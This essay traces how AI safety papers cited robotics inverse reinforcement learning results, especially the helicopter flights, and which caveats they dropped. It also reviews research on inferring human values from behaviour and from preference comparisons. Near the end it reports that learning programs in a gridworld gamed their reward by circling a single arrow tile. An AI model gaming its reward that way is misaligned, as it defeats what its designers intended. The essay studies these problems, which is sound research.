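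Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI*, a talk from January 2017, omits the line about algorithms and theorems from the corresponding slide. He may have been shortening the slide. But the later talk also presents its main result, that people are better off with the robot than without it, as a "Desired theorem" still to be proved. The talk does not mention any of Abbeel's robots, although its title slide credits joint work with him and others.

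In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the same period, Russell explained the sort of proof he had in mind. Suppose a robot has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected benefit is 2. If it first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the expected benefit is 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In this example, the advantage disappears if the owner makes the wrong decision 40% of the time.

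A proof can cover every possible reward function, which no number of flights could do, but it holds only for people who fit its assumptions. Russell called those assumptions "reasonable (if not strictly true)". For IRL, he cited only the papers from 1998 and 2000. He also repeated two earlier practical reasons for hope, the mass of data on human behaviour and the commercial incentive. He illustrated the second with a household robot that cooks the family cat and puts its whole industry out of business. The essay describes walking robots and self-driving cars as "largely solved", but only as a sign of progress in AI generally.

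*An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, a research proposal meant to "bridge the gap between robotics and AI safety", treats it as an open question how well existing remedies, including IRL, would deal with robots that misinterpret simple instructions over a lifetime of learning.

### What each text used the citations for

None of the formal papers discussed here cited a robot as direct evidence that a machine can learn human values. Taylor and colleagues came closest, citing robotics work as evidence about imitation. Amodei and colleagues used the robotics work to make narrower points, as did Amin, Jiang and Singh. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew methods from it.

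| Text | Robotics or IRL work cited | Use | Hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Superintelligence 21* | A quadcopter | Background: an example of related research | Makes no claim about human values |
| Taylor and colleagues | The 2010 helicopter paper; guided cost learning | Evidence that IRL can produce skilled imitation | IRL "may not scale safely" |
| Amodei and colleagues, on exploration | Abbeel and Ng's 2005 paper; Ross, Gordon and Bagnell; guided cost learning | Narrower point: demonstrations can reduce dangerous exploration | It "might" be possible in advanced systems |
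| Amodei and colleagues, on reward hacking | Ng and Russell's 2000 paper; guided cost learning | Narrower point: learn the reward in advance and fix it | The machine cannot improve the reward later |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method; maximum margin planning; maximum entropy IRL | Background and methods | Ordinary IRL has two flaws |
| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | The 2006 and 2008 helicopter papers | Narrower point: a program can do a task without identifying the reward | The learned reward may be unsafe in other tasks |
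| Sotala | Ng and Russell's 2000 paper; no robot | Background | Nobody had defined human values well enough |
| Russell, 2016 slides | No robot | Appeal to existing theorems | People are irrational and inconsistent |
| Russell, January 2017 slides | No robot | Appeal to a theorem still to be proved | People only "usually" act on their values |
| Russell, essay | The 1998 and 2000 theory papers; cooperative IRL | Appeal to proofs in simple cases | The assumptions are not strictly true |

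## Which caveats the citations dropped

The robotics papers described their limits fairly candidly, but the safety papers that cited them repeated only some of those limits. For example, the helicopter team reported that people had chosen the reward weights by hand. Neither of the safety papers that cited the flights as a success mentioned this.

A dropped caveat weakens the proof-of-concept argument if restoring it would undermine one of the argument's premises. Otherwise, the citation is only loosely worded. The table applies this test to the three papers from 2016 and 2017 that relied on robotics results: the agenda by Taylor and colleagues, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Amodei and colleagues, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Amin, Jiang and Singh. It excludes the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who borrowed methods from the robotics papers but did not rely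 on their results.

| Limit | Kept by | Dropped by | What the loss weakens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People chose the helicopter's reward weights | Neither paper that cited the flights | Taylor and colleagues; Amin, Jiang and Singh | The argument |
| Engineers chose the features | Amin, Jiang and Singh, as an assumption in their theorems | Taylor and colleagues | The argument |
| The helicopter had a model of how it flies | Amodei and colleagues, in part | Taylor and colleagues | The argument, slightly |
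| The later flights relied on a learned path | None | Taylor and colleagues | An argument about values, but not one about imitation |
| Matching or predicting behaviour does not reveal the true reward | Amin, Jiang and Singh | Taylor and colleagues, in the citation but not in their wider argument | The argument |
| The task was narrow and success was easy to see | All three, at least in part | None | Nothing |

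### Weights and features

Omitting that the weights were chosen by hand is serious because it hides that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produced unsafe weights from a real pilot's flight. Someone who reads only that IRL was "successfully applied" to helicopters will think the algorithm worked there. The argument's first premise is that IRL inferred what a skilled person wanted, but here people did that themselves.

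Amin, Jiang and Singh cited the 2006 flights as a success for rules of thumb that choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour, but they dropped the caveat that engineers made the choice. Including it would have supported their main point that behaviour alone does not determine which reward is correct.

The features also depended heavily on the engineers' choices. Abbeel and colleagues' first controllers switched the real helicopter's controls rapidly between high and low values, so the team added a penalty on changes in the controls. Flips and rolls need some fast changes, so for these the program planned the control inputs in advance, and the team penalised only unplanned changes.

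For the funnels, the team added a running total of past orientation errors, with each error shrinking by 1% per time step. At ten steps a second, an error keeps 37% of its original size after ten seconds. Without the heading part of this total, the helicopter's heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely. A similar total for position didn't help, and giving it more weight often made the controllers unstable.

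The running total compensates for wind and for errors in the model, so its weight would reveal little about what the pilot wanted, even if an algorithm had chosen the weight. The same doubt applies to any claim that a program learned a person's preferences over a list of features, because some of the features may be there only to make the machine work.

Elsewhere in their agenda, Taylor and colleagues wrote that a program can recognise an ambiguous case only if it has the right variables, which is hard to arrange in practice. But they were discussing programs that classify things, such as pictures of tanks, and did not connect the problem to the helicopter.

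### A model of the world

The controllers also relied on a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. The 2006 team expected deliberate exploration to crash the helicopter, so they first fitted the model to the pilot's flying and refitted it after any test flight that went badly. They never needed more than three rounds. This procedure came from a 2005 paper by Abbeel and Ng. Amodei and colleagues cited that paper and kept part of the caveat, since their subject was how a machine can learn the effects of its actions safely.

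In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues used 20 minutes of flying to build a rough model that they could reuse for every manoeuvre. During some manoeuvres, its error in vertical acceleration reached three times the acceleration due to gravity. They therefore fitted a separate model for each moment of a manoeuvre. For the model of moment t, they gave data from moment t′ of the aligned recordings the weight

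exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²),

with σ usually between 1 and 2 seconds. If σ is 1, data from one second away counts for 37% as much as data from the moment itself, and data from two seconds away counts for about 2%. These models were accurate enough for extreme aerobatics, but the team built them only for use near the demonstrated path.

A poor model can also lead a program to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a pilot has to hold the stick two units to the right to stay still in a steady wind. A program whose model leaves out the wind will infer that the pilot doesn't mind using large control inputs, because in that model the pilot could have stayed still with the stick in the centre.

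Still, omitting this caveat harms the argument less than omitting the one about hand-chosen weights. A supporter of value learning can reply that a much more capable machine would have a much better model of the world. That reply does not help with the weights or features, because a perfect model of how a helicopter flies does not show what its pilot wants.

### A path instead of a reward

Taylor and colleagues cited the 2010 paper when they wrote that IRL had achieved human-level performance on the helicopter. This credits IRL with results that came from another method. The helicopter team had tried IRL in 2006, but flew the later manoeuvres by following learned paths.

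In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues described IRL only as related work. In their outline of the procedure, the team chooses the reward function after the program has learned the path. But they inconsistently titled their section on learning the path "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations", so a reader who skimmed the headings could reasonably conclude that the paper was about IRL.

The mix-up hardly affects what Taylor and colleagues wanted to show, since following a pilot's path is imitation whatever the method is called. It matters more for an argument about values, because the path doesn't include the pilot's reasons for flying it.

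Abbeel and colleagues expected their method to be useful beyond the manoeuvres the pilot had demonstrated. They suggested building a library of short learned paths, which a separate planner could join for new missions. But whoever instructed the planner would have to supply each mission's purpose. Even within a single manoeuvre, some of the guidance came from rules rather than behaviour, such as the rule that a flip should stay in place, which they compared to the advice a novice pilot receives.

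### What the program found out

Abbeel and Ng warned in their 2004 paper that their program might never recover the expert's reward. Taylor and colleagues left out this warning when they cited the paper for a system that imitates a person "by learning the reward function the human is (approximately) optimizing". They added that Ziebart and colleagues had turned this into a "well-posed optimization problem".

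This is only half right, because the maximum entropy method settles the probability of each route but not the person's exact weights.

Without this caveat, any robot that performs well seems to have discovered its teacher's goals. Taylor and colleagues did not believe that, and they turned to imitation because they had doubts about learned goals. Their argument includes the caveat, but other writers can easily reuse their citation, which omits it, without the argument.

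Amin, Jiang and Singh kept this caveat, since the problem it describes was the subject of their paper.

### A task with a visible standard

The safety papers did better at conveying how narrow the robots' tasks were. The helicopter team could measure its success directly. It defined a good funnel as one in which the helicopter passes through the same points on every circuit, and its instruments could usually locate the helicopter to within 25 centimetres.

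Abbeel and colleagues had no formal proof that their controllers would cope with changes in the helicopter's mass, engine or surroundings. They wrote that the system appeared nearly as reliable as a human pilot on most manoeuvres, and that a good record is also the only "guarantee" for human pilots. This standard is sensible for a model helicopter, since a crash would damage little besides the helicopter.

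Taylor and colleagues wanted much stronger guarantees. Elsewhere in the agenda, they described a task with no visible standard of success, in which a program writes a novel and a person judges it. The program may plagiarise, and even a more intelligent person may miss it, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. Anyone who reads the whole agenda is unlikely to think that success with a helicopter carries over to tasks like this.

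### The same loss outside AI safety

Researchers with no particular interest in AI safety also left out the fact that the helicopter's reward weights were chosen by hand. Arora and Doshi described the helicopter as an early application that brought IRL significant attention in the 2019 revision of their 2018 survey of IRL. In a sentence that was not in the 2018 version, they wrote that the pilot's "sophisticated preferences over 24 features were learned from recorded behavior data using IRL", and that this reward was then used to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The sentence is wrong about the weights and misleading about the features, at least one of which was there to correct the controller's errors.

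The sentence is still in the 2021 journal version, although Arora and Doshi corrected other passages nearby. They changed which car's driver the program models in their example of a car merging onto a motorway, and they redefined the discount factor as a weight on future rewards instead of past ones. An author can find mistakes like these by rereading the text, but finding the helicopter mistake requires going back to the 2006 paper.

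Arora and Doshi do explain that many rewards can fit the same behaviour, and that the learned reward may differ from the true one. They also list the taxi study separately, as a case of learning to predict behaviour. But they omit that engineers had rejected the rewards IRL returned in one of its best-known applications, so a reader learns only that IRL can return the wrong reward in theory.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gave much the same account a year later. It said that one can observe a helicopter operator and use IRL to infer a reward function for teaching a "physical remote-controlled helicopter". It cited the 2006 paper for this, but that paper calls the person a pilot. Arora and Doshi's survey uses the word "operator" and nearly the same phrase about a physical helicopter. The survey and the 2020 paper both then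 move on to taxi routes, pedestrians and energy-efficient driving, in that order. Ramponi and colleagues probably took the account from the survey, although it is not in their reference list.

| Text | How the helicopter got its reward |
| --- | --- |
| Abbeel and colleagues (2006), abstract | A pilot's flying helped the team find it |
| The same paper, section on the reward | The team chose the weights by hand, in the spirit of the IRL algorithm |
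| The same paper, conclusion | Apprenticeship learning algorithms determined it |
| Arora and Doshi, 2019 version | IRL learned the pilot's preferences from recorded behaviour |
| Ramponi and colleagues (2020) | IRL inferred it from the operator's behaviour |
| Arora and Doshi, 2021 version | The same as in 2019 |

The abstract is accurate, and the conclusion is the first part that leaves out the engineers. Reading only the abstract, which people often blame for this kind of error, therefore doesn't explain it here.

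Ramponi and colleagues kept the caveat about features. They warned that badly chosen features can cause a program to infer someone's intentions incorrectly, with dangerous results in a self-driving car, and recommended checking learned rewards in simulation. They also tested their method more strictly than anyone could test the helicopter's reward. In one experiment, a simulated agent learned to move around a grid with five kinds of area, each with a known weight between −5 and 7, so the researchers could measure how far the inferred weights were from the true ones.

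### Whether this is citation distortion

Greenberg (2009), in *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, studied how citations can make a weak claim look well established by tracing one medical claim through 675 citations among 242 papers. The claim was that a protein called beta amyloid injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. It gained authority partly because authors tended not to cite papers that weakened it. Papers with no relevant data of their own also repeated it, which Greenberg called amplification. Some authors changed a claim when citing it, for example by presenting a hypothesis as a fact, which Greenberg called invention.

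Of Greenberg's categories, invention best fits the sentence about the 24 features, because it explains the origin of the weights differently from the paper it cites. Ramponi and colleagues' account resembles amplification, though it is a single repetition and Greenberg's network contained many more. There is no sign of bias against unfavourable papers, since the unfavourable result is in the cited paper itself. The claim Greenberg studied was also in doubt, whereas the helicopter did fly, and the citations are wrong only about which method was responsible.

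The name "apprenticeship learning" is a simpler explanation for much of the confusion. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues used it for both the model-learning algorithm, which they followed, and the IRL algorithm, which they did not follow strictly. By 2010 they were also using it for learning a path. Anyone who remembered the title of the 2004 paper, "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning", could easily take the later uses to mean IRL as well.

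### In defence of the citations

Taylor and colleagues surveyed eight research topics and gave IRL four sentences, which left no room to describe the weights, features, models and paths. But they could have been accurate in the same space by writing that learning from demonstrations had achieved human-level helicopter flight. This would have supported their point about imitation just as well.

Safety writers could also point to the helicopter team's own account. Besides the conclusion of the 2006 paper, they could cite *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control*, which says that demonstrations had allowed the team to learn "appropriate choices of target trajectories and reward parameters". It would be unreasonable to expect safety writers to correct roboticists' descriptions of their own robot.

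The engineers' adjustments followed the algorithm's logic, but the engineers also rejected weights that looked dangerous. Abbeel and colleagues wrote that "the algorithm still converged in a small number of iterations", as though the engineers had only carried out its steps by hand. If they had, it would be fair to credit IRL. They could reject dangerous weights because they already knew what safe flying looks like and could foresee what a bad set of weights would do. People may be able to check a machine's account of their values in the same way, but only if they can foresee its consequences as clearly.

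Taylor and colleagues warned that IRL "may not scale safely", a caution missing from many citations, but they attributed the danger to the demonstrators' shortcomings. In the helicopter work, the algorithm's weights were often unsafe to fly even though the demonstrator was an expert pilot performing a task he knew well.

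## The caveat that was kept: people do not act optimally

Safety writers did discuss one limit of the robot experiments at length. The methods assume that the demonstrator acts almost optimally, but people often don't, especially in matters that affect their own lives.

An expert pilot is a favourable case for IRL. The pilot has practised the manoeuvre many times, sees mistakes immediately and has no chance to procrastinate. The remaining errors tend to fall on different sides of the intended path, so the Stanford team could estimate the path by combining several flights. A person who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same error each time. Combining a thousand days of that behaviour would not remove the error, and would strengthen the mistaken inference that the person wants to smoke.

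### Donuts and temptation

The smoker comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, who tried to infer preferences without treating every error as random. Their imaginary agent usually picks the option with the highest expected value, with some random slips, but it can also go wrong in two systematic ways. It may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for only

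1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets the strength of the effect. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the agent takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so from a distance the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the day comes, it changes its mind.

In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. Suppose the cafe is worth 20 to her, the donut store is worth 10, and k is 1. At the start, the cafe is six steps away and counts as 2.9, while the donut store is four steps away and counts as 2. At the donut store's door, the donut store counts as 10 and the cafe, two steps away, counts as 6.7. Beth has the same preferences but foresees the temptation. She takes an eight-step route that avoids the donut store, because the cafe counts as 2.2 from eight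 steps away, which is still more than the donut store's 2.

The program works backwards from such walks, using Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness. In one test, its data showed the same person eating at the donut store twice and reaching the cafe once, by the long route. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The full version gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe.

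Evans and colleagues then showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% chose the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak evidence of agreement, since both figures are close to an even split. Better support comes from another experiment, in which 120 people already had reason to think the walker liked the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

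The walkers were imaginary, so the researchers had no true preferences to check against and used people's opinions as the standard. They wanted later work to find a better standard. They also chose in advance which errors the program would consider, so a bias missing from their list could still mislead it. They did not cite any robot as evidence that preferences can be learned.

### Why more data is not enough

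In a 2015 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem", which assumes unlimited data and computing power. A program has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was "wide open".

The table is enough to copy the person perfectly, but doing better than the person also requires knowing which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the table doesn't label them. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but an accurate model reproduces the mistakes too. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". He doubted that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

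Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks, in which people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. "So far this has been good enough," he wrote. IRL can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. His account fairly describes the robotics results, although the post mentions no robots. He accepted that IRL works on such tasks but rejected the premise that it can be extended to human values without a new idea.

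In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans showed how a wrong model of human error can mislead a program. In their example, someone has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious, and finishing early is only very slightly better than finishing late. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never. This person waits until the last day, as people often do with things they care about. If tedious work tomorrow seems half as bad as the same work today, waiting one more day looks attractive every day until the deadline.

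Steinhardt and Evans ran two programs on this case. One assumed near-optimal behaviour, and after the writer had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the writer not caring about the paper. When the writer finished the paper, the program attributed the whole history to randomness, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. The other program allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to the writer not caring.

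A program can also predict well with the wrong reward. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a program that infers a reward for boredom is right 99% of the time. A program that correctly infers a reward for the goal but makes small errors elsewhere may score lower. Predictive accuracy, the measure that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, can therefore be higher for the wrong explanation.

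Steinhardt and Evans added that IRL needs unusually clean data. When an expert parks a car, a computer can record the car's position and every movement of the controls. A program given a video of two pilots in a cockpit must first work out what they are doing. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it isn't clear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values.

They still considered IRL promising. They cited Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) as sources for the method and explained it with an imaginary self-driving car, but did not mention any robot's success.

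### A preference and its exact opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about this problem. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. As in Christiano's easy problem, the program is given the complete policy.

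They proved that every reward function, however strange, belongs to some pair that explains the policy. One can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Suppose that Alice always eats at the donut store:

| Alice's reward | Alice's planner | What would help Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donuts 1, cafe 0 | Picks the best option | Bringing donuts |
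| Donuts −1, cafe 0 | Picks the worst option | Keeping donuts away |
| Donuts 0, cafe 0 | Eats donuts whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |
| Donuts 1, cafe 2 | Gives in to the nearest temptation | Getting past the donut store |

The top two rows are exact opposites. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

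The two minus signs cancel, so the pairs predict the same behaviour from Alice in every environment. Watching the same person in several environments can separate two rewards when the person is known to act optimally, but it can't separate these pairs.

When theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. In their 2018 NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the pair in which Alice hates donuts is about as simple as the one in which she loves them. The pair in which Alice wants nothing is also very simple, because a short program can build it from her policy, and every other pair must also contain enough information to produce that policy. These results hold for any reasonable programming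 language, though one could invent an odd language in which the right pair is a single symbol.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, though only as a conjecture, that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than these. A realistic account of human bias would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that anything simpler produces the same behaviour, because the brain is complicated too. If the conjecture is false, preferring simpler pairs might rule out the one in which Alice wants nothing, but it would still leave open whether she loves donuts or hates them.

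They accepted that IRL methods "can perform well on many well-specified problems", but said the methods could never establish a reasonable reward function for a person, "no matter how powerful they become", without assumptions that observation cannot supply. On this view, a helicopter that flies well is no evidence that a machine could learn values from behaviour alone.

### Breaking the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann called the missing premises "normative assumptions" and saw "no reason for despair". Even a weak assumption can help. If we assume that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random, we can rule out the possibility that Alice hates donuts and is picking the worst option. A program would still need further assumptions to tell whether she prefers donuts or keeps giving in to temptation.

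One reply is that people solve this problem every day. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note that people can infer someone's goal even when that person fails to reach it. They built a program meant to do the same. It models a person who plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again, so a failed attempt can still be evidence of the goal.

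Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation. This is encouraging, because programmers could try to find those assumptions and build them in. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People's everyday success at understanding one another may not extend to the questions they disagree on, which are often the ones that matter most for values.

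*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose reward is already known. For example, researchers have estimated how skilled a driver is by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles. The program can then apply what it has learned about people's mistakes to tasks with unknown rewards, if people make similar mistakes there.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. If a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%, the doctor apparently considers a missed illness four times as bad as a needless treatment. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes such trade-offs easier to identify, and that under certain conditions a program can identify them exactly even if the decision maker does not act optimally.

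A third source of information is a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function consistent with all these limits. Suppose an apple is worth r and a pear 1 − r. One person always picks apples and loses at most 0.2 by doing so, so r is at least 0.4. Another always picks pears and loses at most 0.4, so r is at most 0.7. Each new demonstrator can narrow the range. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can recover the rewards that fit optimal behaviour, even if none of them comes close to acting optimally.

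The limits also exclude the explanation that someone always picks the worst option. But somebody has to set the limits. If the first person actually loses 0.6, the true value of r is 0.2, which the program has ruled out. It is much easier to judge how far a pilot's flying is from the best possible flight than how far a person's life is from the best possible life.

### Which errors are tolerable

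No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three most common assumptions about demonstrators. These are perfect optimality; Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of an action rises exponentially with its long-term value; and maximum causal entropy, in which the person seeks both reward and a degree of randomness.

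They used two standards of success. The weaker one required the learned reward to lead to the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one required it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumption | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | None | None, and even error-free data is not enough |
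| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The assumption of Boltzmann rationality can be somewhat wrong and still be useful. A later summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a person who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality misjudges how this person makes mistakes, but still learns a reward that gives the correct optimal policies. A pilot's occasional slips are probably of this kind, but the smoker's mistakes are not, because the smoker takes the worse action most of the time.

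Under each of the three assumptions, an error in the discount factor or in the model of how the world responds to actions can lead to the wrong reward function being inferred. For example, suppose that a reward function includes a bonus of 9 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 9 and cancels the bonus, so a program cannot tell from behaviour whether either exists. If the correct factor is 0.8, the penalty counts as 8, and going through the room is worth 1. A program that assumes 0.9 may therefore include the bonus and penalty in the reward function it infers, even though they can change which choice is best.

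These results require an exact match, but Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward. They returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), this time with a measure of distance between rewards that is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. They concluded that even a slight error in the assumed model of behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

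*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, describes an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. It also reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. People's behaviour can also change while they are being observed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators, including that of Evans and his co-authors, assumed that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed.

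In 2026, Villin and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for an expert who behaves as if pursuing a reward close to the true one, perhaps because the expert is slightly mistaken about the task. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the expert would, apart from the usual error from limited data. This would suit a pilot with a slightly wrong idea of a perfect loop, but it is less reassuring about the smoker, whose behaviour fits a reward far from the true one.

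Unlike the earlier critics, Skalse and Abate cited a robotics result. Their 2022 paper gives the 2010 helicopter paper as an example of using IRL to learn "a good reward function" from demonstrations, but those flights followed a learned path and used weights that engineers had chosen. The mistake does not affect their theorems, and they wrote mainly with preference learning in mind, not imitation.

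## Preference comparisons and the new role of the robot citations, 2017 to 2022

From 2017, safety researchers increasingly showed people two pieces of behaviour and asked which was better. People's judgements can contain information about their values that their behaviour hides. For example, a smoker who wants to quit still smokes every day, but might well say, if asked, that a day without cigarettes was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made these comparisons practical for training large neural networks. Robots stayed in the experiments, but safety researchers mostly stopped citing the helicopter and the taxis.

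### Learning from pairs of clips

The method needs no demonstrator. A program starts by moving more or less at random, and three processes then run side by side:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the program's policy, using whatever reward the reward model currently predicts.
2. The system cuts clips of one or two seconds from the program's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that no comparison is possible, in which case the researchers discard the pair.
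3. Training adjusts the reward model, a neural network, to fit all the answers so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip. If the scores in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Suppose a simulated robot lurches forward in clip A and stands steadily in clip B, and the model gives them totals of 2 and 1. It predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A, but the person chooses B. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The error is 1.31 here and would have been 0.31 if the person had chosen A. Training therefore lowers A's total and raises B's. If the totals become 1.2 and 1.8, the model gives B a 65%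 chance.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the model never assigns an answer a probability above 95%.

Ziebart and colleagues had used the same exponential rule for taxi routes, but their denominator had a term for every possible route, while a comparison of two clips needs only two terms.

Comparisons can also answer questions that demonstrations leave open. In the corridor of four rooms, a walker who gets a reward of 5 in room 3 and one who gets it in room 1 both head for room 4, so watching them never reveals which reward each has. But if the same person compares a clip of a walker standing in room 1 with a clip of one standing in room 3, a single correct answer distinguishes the two rewards. Because the answer may be wrong, this method also needs an assumption about human error,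 namely that people choose what they want apart from random slips.

Christiano and colleagues credited Akrour and colleagues with the basic approach and followed Wilson and colleagues in how they asked for comparisons. Roboticists such as Daniel and colleagues had already trained robots on human ratings. The advance by Christiano and colleagues was in scale, since the methods of Akrour and Wilson relied on hand-written features and had worked only on much simpler problems.

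### An hour of judgements and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the program and used only to score it.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: strong on the driving game Enduro, stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
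| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused when the background changed |

Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. Their answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as simulated answers calculated from the true reward. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, though, people did better than the simulated judge, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In Enduro, the judges gave the program credit for getting closer to other cars,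 which helped it learn to overtake.

These are good results for so little human effort, but those with human judges come from a single run of each task, and members of the research team, not contractors, judged two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours.

Judging the backflip for Christiano and colleagues took about an hour, roughly as long as Abbeel and colleagues had spent choosing weights by hand for their simulated helicopter flip in 2006, but nobody had to write a reward for the backflip. Abbeel and colleagues then had to make their flip work on a real helicopter, while Christiano and colleagues did not attempt theirs on a real machine. In both cases, an onlooker could tell within seconds whether the flip had worked.

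### IRL as the method for tasks people can demonstrate

IRL has a small role in the 2017 paper. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues wrote that anyone with demonstrations can "extract a reward function" with IRL and train an agent on it. In the conference version, they wrote instead that IRL or imitation learning can "copy the demonstrated behavior". In both versions they added that these approaches do not directly apply to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's.

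So a robot now illustrated where IRL stops working. The point was fair but limited, since IRL can still be used for any task with a competent demonstrator. A helicopter's body isn't human either, but some people have spent years learning to fly one by radio control. The conference wording is also closer to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee, which covered performance but not the reward.

The preprint cites guided cost learning, the method behind the plate-stacking robot, as one of several recent examples of reward learning with large networks. It does not cite the helicopter or taxi work. Christiano and Amodei had used guided cost learning as evidence the year before in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but the preprint treats it only as related work. The preprint also describes preference comparisons as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the person can only state preferences, but the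 related-work section of the conference version leaves this out.

### The helicopter next to human preferences

In slides from August 2017, Tom Everitt of the Australian National University listed the newer evidence, human preferences, beside the older "Helicopter flight". This makes the two look like the same kind of result and hides the engineers' part in the helicopter's reward.

Everitt also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small test worlds for AI safety. Some of these worlds have both a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers actually wanted. In one, a boat is meant to sail around a track and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn just as much by going back and forth over a single arrow, and both of the learning programs tested did so.

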